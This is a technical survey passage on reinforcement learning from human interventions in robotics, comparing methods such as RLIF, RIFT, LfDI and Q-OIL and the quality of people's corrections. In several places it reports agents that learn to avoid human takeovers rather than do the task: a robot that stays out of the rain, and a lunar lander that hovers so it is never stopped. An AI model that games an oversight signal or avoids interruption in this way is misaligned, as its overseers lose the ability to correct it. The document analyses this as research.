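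The experiments are better evidence. The simulated experts ranged from strong to very weak, but each used a separate value function to decide when to take over. Scores are scaled so that a strong reference policy gets 100, except on the pen task, where they are success rates.

| Task | Expert's level | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | about 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 |
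| Rotating a pen | about 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walker | about 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Two-legged walker | about 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopper | about 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| One-legged hopper | about 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With the weakest experts, RLIF scored far above them on all three tasks, while HG-DAgger stayed much closer to their level. Random takeovers did worse throughout, and much worse with the weakest expert on the walking task, so the timing of the takeovers carried information.

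But the experts' judgement was unusually good. They normally stepped in whenever the agent's action was worth over 3% less than their own, according to a value function trained on strong data. When Luo and colleagues gave the weakest walking expert a value function trained on poor data, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 34. All the methods began with 10 to 50 recorded episodes from a strong policy, so the weak expert was never the only source of good behaviour.

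After about 20 minutes of training on a real robot arm, with a real person intervening, RLIF inserted a peg with 1.5 mm of clearance in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. Training on both tasks started from five imperfect demonstrations.

RLIF deliberately gives up safe interruptibility because its only objective is to avoid takeovers. In the warehouse example, its robot would learn to stay out of the rain. RLIF penalizes every takeover as if it were the agent's fault, so any behaviour that keeps the person from stepping in counts as a success.

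### Emergency stops and the lander that never lands

The last of these problems is easiest to see with an *emergency stop*, where the person only ends the attempt. The data then show that the person pressed the button, but contain no human segment to imitate or to learn a recovery from.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lunar lander with a supervisor who stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The lander trained with RLIF learned to avoid the ground altogether, so it never triggered a stop and its behaviour was perfect under RLIF's reward.

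Landing gently and hovering both earn 0. Pronovost and colleagues show that once a policy avoids all stops, RLIF has nothing left to maximise except the randomness bonus in its underlying algorithm. That bonus favours whichever safe behaviour leaves the most room for random actions, and a lander hovering far from the ground has plenty. If the supervisor instead stopped every action that differed from the best one, only the best policy would avoid all stops. RLIF's own experiments were closer to this second case, because their simulated experts reacted to small mistakes in any state.

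Their alternative, RIFT, starts from a policy $\pi_0$ that already has some idea of the task, for example from behaviour cloning. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)]\big)\Big],$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of a stop and the second term penalises the new policy for departing from the old one. Among behaviours that avoid every stop, this amounts to a reward of $\log \pi_0(a \mid s)$, so the policy prefers actions that the original policy found likely. A lander that used to head for the ground keeps doing so, but more gently.

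RIFT landed successfully and outperformed RLIF on the lander and on two simulated walking and running tasks. The gap was largest when the original policy was good and the supervisor tolerated large mistakes. RIFT also did better than RLIF when the stops came a fixed number of steps late. But it can't supply knowledge that the original policy lacks. When Pronovost and colleagues started from a policy trained only to avoid stops, with a success rate of almost 50%, RIFT hardly changed that rate. The supervisors in all of these experiments were programs.

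A stop also affects value estimates in systems that have a task reward. If the software records it as an ordinary end to the episode, the target leaves out any future reward, so the last action gets a target of 0 even if the robot could have gone on to succeed. The interruption then changes Q-learning's estimates, which it otherwise would not. To prevent this, the learner has to bootstrap from the state in which the person pressed the button, as it would at any other step.

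### Takeovers that come late

RLIF applies a penalty of −1 to the step before a takeover. But Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people mostly take over in response to a stall, so the mistake often happened earlier and the penalty is applied to an ordinary action.

Given enough data, bootstrapping can move the blame from the steps just before a takeover to the mistake that led to it. Suppose the robot makes a mistake and takes three harmless steps before the person reacts. With a discount factor of 0.9, the third harmless step gets −1 and the mistake eventually gets $-0.9^3 \approx -0.73$. If a takeover was unavoidable after the mistake, all actions in each later state end up with equally bad values, and the critic rates an alternative higher only in the state where the robot made the mistake. With few takeovers, though, the critic has no data on the alternatives in the later states and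 overestimates them, so the policy changes its harmless steps first.

A late takeover causes a different problem for imitation. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drifts off its path until a person steers it away from a tree. Cloning the correction teaches the robot to swerve around trees but not to stay on the path, because the person wasn't in control when the drift began. In the peg example, pure cloning likewise has no human action for the state in which the robot chose to tilt the peg, whereas a critic with a task reward can learn that 0.656 is less than 0.9.

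Zhu and colleagues measured how delay affects HG-DAgger, using a simulated humanoid and a programmed expert. They used datasets of equal size, so only the timing differed. Average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

Their remedy, LfDI, learns a cost for each action from the timing of the takeovers. After each one, the person rates how late it was on a four-point scale, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that had already happened or could no longer be prevented. The algorithm then compares short stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in a takeover should cost more in total than one that didn't, provided the person was at least as strict when watching the second. From many such pairs, the network works out which actions in the stretch were probably to blame. A second loss adds noise to the person's actions and trains the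 network to give them a cost equal to the size of the noise, which keeps the costs realistic. Finally, the policy minimises

$$c(s,\pi(s))^2 + \lVert \pi(s) - a_H \rVert^2,$$

with the cost term on all states, the cloning term only where the person acted, and a small penalty on the network's weights.

With real people supervising a simulated car on a busy four-lane highway, LfDI's policy travelled 928 units on average and crashed or left the road in 34% of runs. HG-DAgger's policy travelled 510 units and failed in 85% of runs. An earlier method that marks the few steps before each takeover as bad and steps well before it as good failed in every run. The improvement was smaller on a roundabout, where LfDI completed 72% of attempts and HG-DAgger completed 61%. At a left turn across traffic, LfDI had fewer failures but didn't complete the turn more often.

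LfDI depends on reasonably accurate ratings. When Zhu and colleagues replaced people's ratings with the level of attention those people had been asked to keep, the highway failure rate rose from 34% to 58%. That is well below HG-DAgger's rate, so even rough information about delay helps. The cloning term still assumes that whatever the person did after taking over was right.

### Rewarding the person's steps

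Instead of penalising the agent for needing help, a designer could reward the steps the person takes. The failed trial by Peng and colleagues, who gave each human step a reward of +1 before settling on PVP's fixed value labels, shows how badly this can go. In the peg example with no other reward, the tilt would be worth

$$0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 = 3.10,$$

and the sideways movement, after which the robot finishes alone, would be worth nothing. If the person never let go, the tilt's value would approach 9.

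A reward like this also makes off-policy learning unsafe here, because the lift earns the +1 only if the person performs it. A task reward avoids this problem because the lift has the same outcome whoever performs it. With the +1, Q-learning updates its values as if the robot could earn the same reward by lifting the peg itself, and it passes the inflated value back to the tilt.

Q-OIL, the method of Teegavarapu and colleagues, keeps the idea of a bonus but stops it from travelling backwards. It uses two critics. The *task critic* learns from the task reward alone:

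$$y_{\text{task}} = r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a').$$

The *optimistic critic* adds a small bonus $b$ on human steps, but takes the value of the next state from the task critic:

$$y_{\text{opt}} = r + b \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{human step}] + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s', a').$$

In both targets, $a'$ comes from the current policy. The actor maximises the optimistic critic's values and also has a light cloning term.

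Suppose the bonus is 0.1. With a single critic that bootstraps from itself, the four human steps would add

$$0.1 \times (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) = 0.31$$

to the tilt, raising it from 0.656 to 0.97. It would then beat the sideways movement, which is still worth 0.9, and the robot would learn to tilt the peg. With separate critics, the tilt stays at 0.656. The person's lift rises from 0.729 to 0.829, and no bonus from the later human steps reaches it.

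The leak grows with the length of the takeover. In the original peg episode, the person acted for 30 steps and the discount factor was 0.99. Even Q-OIL's default bonus of 0.025 per step would add 0.64 to the value of the robot's last press, more than the final reward's 0.49.

Teegavarapu and colleagues showed the problem in a 20-by-20 grid, where an agent learned to walk to a goal with help from an unreliable expert. With a single critic, the bonus spread to every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With separate critics, the values rose steadily towards the goal and the agent reached it.

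The same pattern appeared on three simulated manipulation tasks with a programmed supervisor. As the bonus increased from 0.01 to 0.5, success stayed roughly stable with separate critics but fell with a single critic. These results are good evidence for separating the critics. They also suggest that the exact size of the bonus matters little once the leak is closed.

The bonus uses information that HIL-SERL's losses leave out. Early in training, when the task critic values everything near the rim at about zero, the optimistic critic already values the person's lift at $b$, which gives the actor a direction to try. Unlike a cloning loss, the bonus can move the person's action ahead of one with a higher task value only if the two values differ by less than $b$.

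Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus fades by itself as takeovers become rare, because human steps make up a shrinking share of the replay buffer. This is true of its average effect, but the bonus for a particular action fades only if the robot also performs that action without help, adding transitions that carry no bonus. A human action that the robot never repeats keeps its full bonus in the optimistic critic. With the default setting, a poor correction can therefore stay ranked first only if its value under the task critic is within 0.025 of the best action's, and the task critic needs enough experience near the takeover to estimate that difference.

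## How good people's corrections are

A bonus or a cloning term on human actions does little harm if people nearly always choose well. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether they do. Each of their eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions, and a person was in control for roughly 40,000 of them. Participants watched two camera views and steered with a space mouse whenever they thought the robot was failing or making no progress.

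To judge these actions, the researchers trained a *reference policy* for each task with RLPD, together with its critic, $Q^*$.

### Counting the steps an action costs

The only reward comes at the end and shrinks with every step of delay, so a value also gives a distance. With a discount factor of 0.99, a value of 0.80 means that the goal is about 22 steps away. The *suboptimality score* of an action is a ratio of two such distances:

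$$\text{Subopt}(s,a) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)},$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of steps to the goal after action $a$, and $a^*$ is the reference policy's choice. If the best action leaves 20 steps and the person's action leaves 30, the score is 1.5. Actions during takeovers averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for full human demonstrations and 1.00, by definition, for the reference policy. Takeover actions scored worse than demonstrations for every participant.

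Taken literally, 3.16 means that human actions more than triple the time remaining on average, which is hard to believe of such small movements. $Q^*$ assumes that the reference policy takes over right after the action, so a slight move in the wrong direction should add about two steps, one to make it and one to undo it. Twenty steps from the goal, the score would be only 1.1. Some scores must therefore be much higher than the average. They could come from actions close to the goal, where two steps are a large share of the time remaining, or from serious mistakes such as dropping the object.

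They could also come from errors in the critic. If it gives an unfamiliar grasp a value of 0.4 when the true value is 0.8, the apparent distance to the goal rises from 22 steps to 91. The gap between takeovers and demonstrations is more trustworthy than either average, because the same critic scored both. But takeovers start in unusual states where the critic is probably less accurate, which may explain part of the gap.

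A second measure covers whole human segments. If the reference policy would need $d_{\text{start}}$ steps to finish from the start of a segment and $d_{\text{end}}$ from its end, a segment of $k$ steps has a progress score of

$$\frac{d_{\text{start}} - d_{\text{end}}}{k}.$$

A 30-step takeover that brings the goal from 60 steps away to 45 scores 0.5, and one that keeps pace with the reference policy scores 1. Of all the human segments, 83.0% scored below 1, which is less bad than it sounds because any pause brings a segment below that. It is more worrying that 30.1% scored below zero, meaning that, by the critic's estimate, they left the robot further from success than when the person stepped in.

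Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared each human action with the action the robot had proposed. The person's action had the higher value in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant.

This comparison probably understates how much the takeovers helped. In the peg episode, pressing against the rim once and then handing over to the reference policy reduces the return very little, so $Q^*$ is almost as high for the press as for the lift. But the real robot would have pressed again, and the person stepped in because of the repeated pressing. The takeover helped by breaking that loop, which a score for single actions doesn't measure. The single-action figures still matter for a cloning loss, because it trains the policy to copy actions one state at a time.

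### When people decide to step in

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding that people react to stalls into a rule for a simulated supervisor, which is likely to take over when the value of the robot's state has changed by less than a threshold over the last few steps. A window of nine steps and a threshold of −0.158 best fitted the human data. With these settings, the value has to fall by more than 0.158 to trigger the rule, so the rule responds to a marked decline rather than a stall.

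On data held back from the fitting, the rule based on recent progress caught 61% of human interventions, but only 17.5% of its predictions were right. A rule based on single bad actions caught 45%, and 11% of its predictions were right. Both figures were about 8% for random guessing at the human intervention rate. Recent progress is the best predictor, but it leaves most of the timing unexplained.

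Six learning methods ranked in the same order with a simulated supervisor that used this rule as they did with four real people. Simulated supervisors that stepped in at random or reacted to single bad actions produced different orders. Many experiments on takeovers use simulated supervisors, so their rankings of methods may depend on an unrealistic rule for stepping in.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, reached a similar conclusion about history with a real robot arm. They used 3,585 corrections from a study in which 120 people could push the arm as it placed shapes into coloured holes. A model given the robot's motion over time could predict when people would step in, so they concluded that people respond to the path so far as well as to the current state. The support is indirect because their comparisons varied the model's features,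 not the amount of history. Removing the distance to the goal from the model improved its predictions, so people may watch how the robot is moving more closely than how far it is from the goal.

Many of those people also waited a long time before correcting the robot. Only 6.5% of the first corrections came before the robot had covered 70% of its planned path.

People's expectations of the robot affect their timing too. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people the same shape-placing task with either a poor robot, which would have succeeded alone in 25% of trials, or a good one, which would have succeeded in 75%. People supervising the poor robot let 11.3% of its failures go uncorrected, compared with 2.8% for the good robot. People supervising the good robot needlessly corrected it in 9.8% of the trials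 where it was going to succeed, compared with 2.0% for the poor one, and they generally stepped in earlier. If people react this way to a robot that improves during training, needless corrections will become more common as the policy gets better. The study didn't test this, because each person saw only one level of competence and neither robot was learning.

### Who was correcting, and what counted as wrong

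All eight participants in the Q-OIL study were already familiar with teleoperation, so people in general might score lower. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) compared 27 people with different amounts of experience. Each watched a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems and could help once per system by placing a waypoint for it to drive to. Novices stepped in earlier than the others, usually in response to obvious signs such as the robot stopping, while experienced operators gave it time to recover on its own.

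The robot explored significantly more ground with help from experienced or intermediate operators than it did alone. Help from novices produced no significant gain, and some of their interventions reduced the area it covered. In one of the four tunnel systems, the robot did better alone than with human help. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 and experienced operators at 6.8, so a learner couldn't have used stated confidence to identify the weaker interventions. However, only five participants were experienced, and placing a waypoint is quite different from steering an arm.

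The controls in the Q-OIL study also limited people, who could move the gripper in three directions and open or close it but couldn't rotate it. This made the robot easier to steer but ruled out any correction that needed rotation. Some of the inefficiency in the scores may therefore come from the interface.

A deeper problem is that the reference policy defines what is optimal. In the states where people had acted, the trained policies preferred different actions, and those actions had $Q^*$ values at least as high as the human ones. Teegavarapu and colleagues think this mostly reflects different strategies, because both the people and the policies succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. For example, a robot can grasp an object from the left or the right and earn the same reward.

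That explanation is plausible, but the scores can't distinguish a different strategy from a mistake. If the reference policy never learned to finish the task from a left-hand grasp, its critic will give that grasp a low value even if it works well for the person. The trained policies may also behave like the reference policy, since HIL-SERL is built on RLPD. So some of the 3.16 probably reflects a difference in strategy rather than poor control, but nobody has measured how much.

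### Consistent in easy states, inconsistent in precise ones

Another way to assess people is to measure how much their actions vary, which needs no reference policy. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, recorded 20 demonstrations of a robot hanging a decorative knot on a hook. They fitted a normal distribution to the operators' actions and calculated its *entropy*, a measure of spread. For movement in one direction with standard deviation $\sigma$, the entropy is

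$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\,\sigma^2),$$

so doubling the standard deviation adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

Entropy was low while the operators were picking up the knot and high in states that required precision. The knot is soft and the hook leaves little room for error, so operators can spend a long time getting the knot onto the hook. This is awkward for imitation, because a robot is likely to need help in the states that require precision. In the peg episode, the person took over at the rim of the hole, not on the way there.

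The measurement comes from full demonstrations of a single task, and people may vary more, or in different places, when they take over from a robot that is already in trouble. It also reflects spread rather than error. Entropy is high when operators approach the hook from different sides, even if every approach works, and a consistent error such as always aiming 2 mm too low does not raise it.

Zhao and colleagues also found clear differences between operators. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, a skilled operator needed 99 steps on average to succeed and an unskilled one needed 125. To make the timing of takeovers more uniform, they wrote a protocol under which operators let the robot carry on after a first serious deviation and step in early only if it goes wrong twice in the same place. They admit that operators can't follow the protocol strictly while working.

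### The first moments of a takeover

A person's corrections may be worst at the start of a takeover, especially on a complicated robot. In *ROVE*, operators take over a humanoid with dexterous hands and a 50-dimensional action space. The robot pauses while an operator in a virtual-reality headset matches its pose, and the software then smooths the switch to human control. Skilled operators still hesitated, pulled the hand back, or needed time to adjust to the robot's position. *ROVE* calls this the *adaptation stage* and separates it from the recovery that follows. It attributes the problem to the lack of touch and force feedback, the robot's joint limits, and the imperfect mapping from a human body to a robot's.

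The researchers didn't score the operators' movements directly, so the evidence that this stage does harm comes from training results. A policy trained with HG-DAgger to imitate whole takeovers also hesitated often, and on at least one of two tasks it did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

A second test moved the boundary between failure and recovery. ROVE's value function normally treats the adaptation stage as part of the robot's failure. When the researchers counted it as part of the recovery instead, the robot erased a whiteboard in 50% of trials, compared with 65% for the closest matching run. Each policy had only 20 trials, so the difference is three successes and could easily be chance.

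The interface causes some of this clumsiness. When control of a robot hand switches directly to a person, the hand may jump to match the person's pose. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) measured large jumps of this kind on a task with a bread clip. With relative retargeting, in which the robot's hand follows changes in the operator's hand pose rather than the pose itself, the grasp stayed stable in nearly all trials. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) warns that a pose mismatch at takeover can also put pose-matching movements into the training data. Its system rolls the robot back, aligns the poses before the person takes over, and blends the hand commands over two seconds.

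### Four ways for a correction to be poor

A single score for quality hides differences that matter to the learner. Suppose the peg needs to move 4 mm sideways.

With *random error*, the person's shifts scatter around 4 mm. Cloning with a squared-distance loss learns their average, so it can tolerate the scatter if it has enough corrections from similar states. If the standard deviation is 2 mm, the average of 16 independent corrections is typically off by 0.5 mm. The same-update treatment can tolerate random error too, and the scatter may even help, because it gives the critic data on the results of several different shifts.

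*Consistent bias* is much worse for imitation. If the person always shifts the peg by 2 mm when 4 mm would be better, more corrections only make the cloned policy reproduce the 2 mm shift more reliably. Even with a task reward, a fixed imitation weight pulls the policy towards 2 mm. Training on the corrections with the same update as the agent's own actions doesn't add this pull, so the policy can learn that 4 mm is better if the agent tries shifts of about that size.

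People may also use *a different valid strategy*. For example, one operator may go round an obstacle on the left and another on the right. Cloning that averages the two sends the robot straight into the obstacle, although neither operator made a mistake. A policy that outputs probabilities can represent both routes but may still switch between them halfway. A critic can give both routes a high value and leave the actor to settle on one. However, if the agent can only complete the route on the right, the critic at first gives a low value to the person's start on the left. The agent then learns little from a good correction, but it isn't pushed to abandon a route that works.

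After a *late entry*, cloning can teach the robot to recover from a mistake but not to avoid it, whereas the same-update treatment can still learn from the task reward that the mistake reduced the return. A *clumsy entry* puts hesitation at the start of each human segment, and cloning teaches the robot to hesitate in the states where it gets stuck. A critic can learn that hesitating delays the reward, but with a discount factor of 0.99, each wasted step lowers the value by only about 1%. Early in training, the critic's errors are likely to be larger than that.

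## What poor corrections do under each treatment

An imitation term can make an agent prefer the person's action even when the agent's own data show that another action is better. The same-update treatment doesn't copy the error in this way, but poor corrections can provide so little useful data that the agent learns slowly or not at all.

### When a margin loss reverses the ranking

Suppose the peg is next to the hole, and the robot can shift it left or right. Shifting right is worth 1.0 and shifting left is worth 0.5. The robot has learned to shift the peg right. The person misreads the camera image, takes over and shifts it left.

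Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, apply TD losses to every transition but the margin loss only to the person's. Let $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ be the learned values of the person's action and the agent's, and let $y_H$ and $y_A$ be their TD targets. To keep the example simple, the targets stay fixed and there is only one TD loss. The agent's action is better by $\Delta = y_A - y_H$. A fraction $p$ of the samples from this state come from takeovers, and the rest come from the agent. As long as $Q_H$ is less than the margin $m$ above $Q_A$, the average loss is

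$$L = p\big[(Q_H - y_H)^2 + \lambda\,(Q_A + m - Q_H)\big] + (1-p)(Q_A - y_A)^2.$$

The loss is lowest where its slope in both values is zero, which gives

$$Q_H = y_H + \frac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad Q_A = y_A - \frac{\lambda p}{2(1-p)}.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$Q_H - Q_A = \frac{\lambda}{2(1-p)} - \Delta,$$

so the agent prefers the worse action whenever

$$\Delta < \frac{\lambda}{2(1-p)}.$$

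With $\lambda = 1$, $p = 0.5$ and a margin of 0.8, the person's action ends up with a value of $0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0$ and the better action with $1.0 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so training has swapped their values. The formula applies here because the person's action leads by only 0.5, which is less than the margin. If the formula gave a lead above 0.8, the margin loss would hold it at 0.8. A smaller margin therefore limits the lead but doesn't prevent the reversal.

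The error also affects earlier states. The agent now shifts left, which is worth 0.5, but its estimate for that action is 1.0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the action that led to this state gets a target of 0.99 instead of 0.495.

This is an illustration, not a prediction about DQfD, because in a real network the two values share weights and the targets change during training. DQfD also has a ten-step TD loss, which would halve the threshold if its targets were the same. Both actions in this example would then have a value of 0.75, so the values would give no basis for choosing the better one.

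### Fewer human samples, or a smaller weight

One might expect the problem to disappear as people step in less often. In this example it doesn't.

| $\lambda$ | $p$ | Ranking reverses if $\Delta$ is below | Value of person's action | Value of better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

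Thinning out the human data lets the better action recover its value, but the value of the person's action stays at 1.00. All samples of that action come from the person, so thinning reduces its TD loss and margin loss in the same proportion. The threshold never falls below $\lambda/2$. Lowering $\lambda$ does work, because it weakens the margin loss without changing the TD loss.

The agent can also correct the ranking by trying the person's action. The margin loss doesn't apply to the agent's transitions, so they pull that action's value back towards 0.5. If 10% of the samples come from the person and the agent splits the rest evenly between the two actions, the person's action falls to about 0.59 and the better one settles at 0.89. If half of the samples come from the person, an even split leaves too few samples of the better action to hold its value up, and the ranking stays reversed.

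### Cloning and fixed labels

When the agent has a separate actor, a cloning term leaves the critic's values at 0.5 and 1.0 and affects only the actor. Suppose the actor chooses the person's action with probability $q$, and its loss is the one that Teegavarapu and colleagues use, applied to this one state:

$$-\big[0.5\,q + 1.0\,(1-q)\big] - \lambda \log q.$$

The minimum is at $q = \min(\lambda/\Delta, 1)$. With the paper's cloning weight of 0.1, the actor would take the worse action 20% of the time, and with a weight of 0.5 or more, it would always do so. The critic still has the right values, so the actor recovers once the weight comes down. After a margin loss, the Q-function itself has to relearn the right values.

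PVP has no such threshold, because its labels stay at +1 and −1 however much better the overridden action was.

Peng and colleagues write that an appendix will show how suboptimal human behaviour damages learning. That appendix contains a mathematical bound but no experiment with poor corrections. It counts the undesired actions that occur during training. An undesired action can happen because the agent chose it and the person failed to step in, which has a probability of at most $\kappa$ per step. It can also happen because the person was in control, which is true for a fraction $\psi$ of steps, and made a mistake, which has a probability of at most $\epsilon$. The expected discounted number of undesired actions is then at most

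$$\frac{\kappa + \epsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}.$$

In PVP's main driving test, the person controlled 37% of the steps and the discount factor was 0.99. If the person missed 1% and made mistakes 5% of the time, the bound would be 2.85. With mistakes 20% of the time, it would be 8.4. These figures describe how safe the car is while someone supervises it, not what the Q-function learns from the mistakes, which is where fixed labels would do harm. As a remedy, Peng and colleagues suggest defining a cost for bad outcomes, which the method otherwise ignores, and training the agent to keep that cost low.

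### How the same update fails

Setting $\lambda$ to zero in the formulas gives values of 0.5 and 1.0 for any $p$ between 0 and 1, so the critic ranks the actions correctly no matter how often the person makes the mistake. But this result assumes that the targets are right and the data contain both actions, and poor corrections can undermine both assumptions.

The critic's targets depend on someone reaching the reward. If one takeover in 20 ends in success, a session with 20 takeovers has a 36% chance of containing no success at all. The initial demonstrations still give the critic examples of reward. But if nothing connects the states where the robot gets stuck to the states in the demonstrations, every action near the rim keeps a value close to zero, whether it comes from a good correction or a poor one.

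Poor corrections also use up training steps. If a robot trains for 10,000 steps, each step a person spends moving the peg the wrong way leaves the robot one fewer of its own. HIL-SERL also samples these human steps more often than the robot's. If its demonstration buffer holds 2,000 steps of demonstrations and 4,000 steps of takeovers, at least a third of every batch comes from takeovers, whether or not they helped.

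A person who steps in too readily can keep the robot from trying the better action. In the example, if the person always took over before the robot could shift right, $p$ would be 1 and the critic would have no data on that action. Working with real robots, Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in at every minor mistake made training less efficient, and that in uncertain states the robot often did better exploring alone within safe limits.

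The critic can detect only errors that affect the reward. If the person forces the peg in and scratches it, a classifier that checks only whether the peg is in counts the attempt as a success. A policy trained under the same-update treatment then learns to force the peg, just as a cloned policy would.

When the reward does reveal the error, the usual result is slower learning. Zhao and colleagues measured this with SiLRI, their method for varying the weight of imitation from state to state. When they removed its imitation term, a robot arm learning to close the lid of a bin reached a similar success rate but needed about 13 minutes longer, in a 40-minute session.

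### Supervisors of different skill

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the effect of skill directly, using programmed supervisors on three simulated tasks: picking up a cube (Lift), moving a can (Can), and fitting a square nut over a peg (Square). The supervisors were policies from different stages of training, which the researchers sorted into four tiers by how often each succeeded alone.

| Tier | Lift | Can | Square |
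|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 42% | 44% | 58% |
| Medium | 60% | 80% | 72% |
| High | 68% | 94% | 82% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With perfect supervisors, most methods learned quickly, and HG-DAgger was competitive. All the methods did worse with weaker supervisors, but Q-OIL, which gives human actions a small bonus, declined least. It outperformed the baselines at every level of supervisor quality, and its lead was largest with the weakest supervisors.

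These results support imitation as a good choice when corrections are near-perfect. They are weaker evidence about the worst case for the same-update treatment, because even the weakest supervisors succeeded about half the time, so the reward was never out of reach. A half-trained policy probably repeats the same mistake in the same state, and consistent errors are the hardest for cloning to average out. People who make more random errors might do less harm to HG-DAgger than these supervisors did.

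Both the supervisor's skill and its timing affected the comparison. HIL-SERL's method did better when the programmed supervisor intervened at random and worse when it reacted to single bad actions, whereas HG-DAgger benefited from those reactions. This fits how the methods learn, since cloning gains from a correction at every mistake, while a critic also needs data on what happens when mistakes go uncorrected.

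### Four people and a short training run

Teegavarapu and colleagues then had four people supervise six methods on the Lift and Can tasks, for 48 runs of 8,000 steps on Lift or 12,000 on Can. HIL-SERL's method and RLIF, which have no imitation term, failed to learn either task in that time. HG-DAgger made some progress, but the researchers concluded that it relied too heavily on imperfect corrections. Q-OIL did best and needed the fewest takeovers, while HIL-SERL's method required much more work from the supervisors. On Can, where an episode lasts around 400 steps, Q-OIL's light cloning term made learning faster and more consistent.

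HIL-SERL can learn from ordinary people's corrections. In the same researchers' earlier study of takeover quality, it learned from eight people and reached about 70% to 80% success in runs that averaged only about 8,300 steps. The robot's starting pose and the goal position never changed in that study, whereas the starting position varied in the comparison of six methods, though over a narrower range than usual. Since people's corrections were imperfect in both studies, this variation probably explains much of the difference in results.

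The result was similar on a real robot arm, where one person supervised three tasks for up to 10,000 steps. HIL-SERL's method learned too little within the step limit, so the baselines were given extra steps on one task to reach a meaningful success rate.

Adding a cloning term doesn't guarantee success either. On a two-armed robot, Teegavarapu and colleagues compared Q-OIL with a version that had the cloning term but no bonus. Both versions learned to correct the movements of a pretrained model. In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle and push it into the side pocket of a backpack. The version without the bonus got much better at picking up the bottle but never completed the task in 30 trials, while Q-OIL completed it in half. When the robot had to pour coffee beans from a test tube, the success rate was 30% without the bonus and 70% with it, over ten trials each. The cloning-only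 version had more human help on both tasks, with 36 takeovers against 17 on the backpack task. So a learner with an imitation term can also fail because it never masters the hardest step, even if it doesn't copy any particular mistake.

### The knot task

Zhao and colleagues compared SiLRI with HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and ConRFT on real robots, with the same person supervising all four methods on each task. ConRFT's imitation weight stayed at 0.5 during practice. The researchers tested each policy on 15 attempts in the training set-up and 15 attempts in which they moved the object.

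| Task | Test | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging a Chinese knot | normal | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| | object moved | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | normal | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| | object moved | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Closing a bin | normal | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | object moved | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Picking up a spoon | normal | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
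| | object moved | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The knot task shows both kinds of failure. HIL-SERL never hung the knot, as one would expect if the critic had too little useful experience. HG-DAgger learned fastest for about the first ten minutes, but its success rate during training then fell to 40% as the operator added more poor corrections. SiLRI held steady at 100% after an hour.

A result of 8 successes against 0 in 15 trials is enough to show a real difference between two policies. It doesn't show how much another training run would differ, and the researchers don't report repeated runs for this comparison. ConRFT's score of zero is also hard to interpret because, although ConRFT had an imitation term, it used its own network and settings, while the other three methods shared theirs.

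In the normal tests, HG-DAgger averaged a 72% success rate over the four tasks, compared with 42% for HIL-SERL. When the researchers moved the objects, putting the robot in situations the person hadn't shown it, the averages fell to 22% and 20%. SiLRI had a similar weakness in its gripper control, which it learned by plain cloning. When someone moved the knot, the arm often reached the new position but failed to close the gripper.

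### A fixed weight that helped and then hurt

On the bin task, Zhao and colleagues also tested a fixed imitation weight by replacing SiLRI's varying weight with a constant 0.5. The robot learned about as quickly as with the full method and could close the lid without help after ten minutes. Its performance later dropped, which they attribute to further poor corrections during training. When they removed the reinforcement-learning term instead, the robot had some success at around ten minutes but did much worse overall.

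These results match the derivation fairly well. Early in training, the critic's value estimates are poor, so copying even a mediocre correction improves the policy. Once the critic ranks actions more accurately, a fixed imitation weight keeps pulling the policy away from actions that the critic correctly rates higher. But the ablation covers a single task, and the researchers didn't vary the quality of the corrections. Their explanation for the late drop is plausible but untested.

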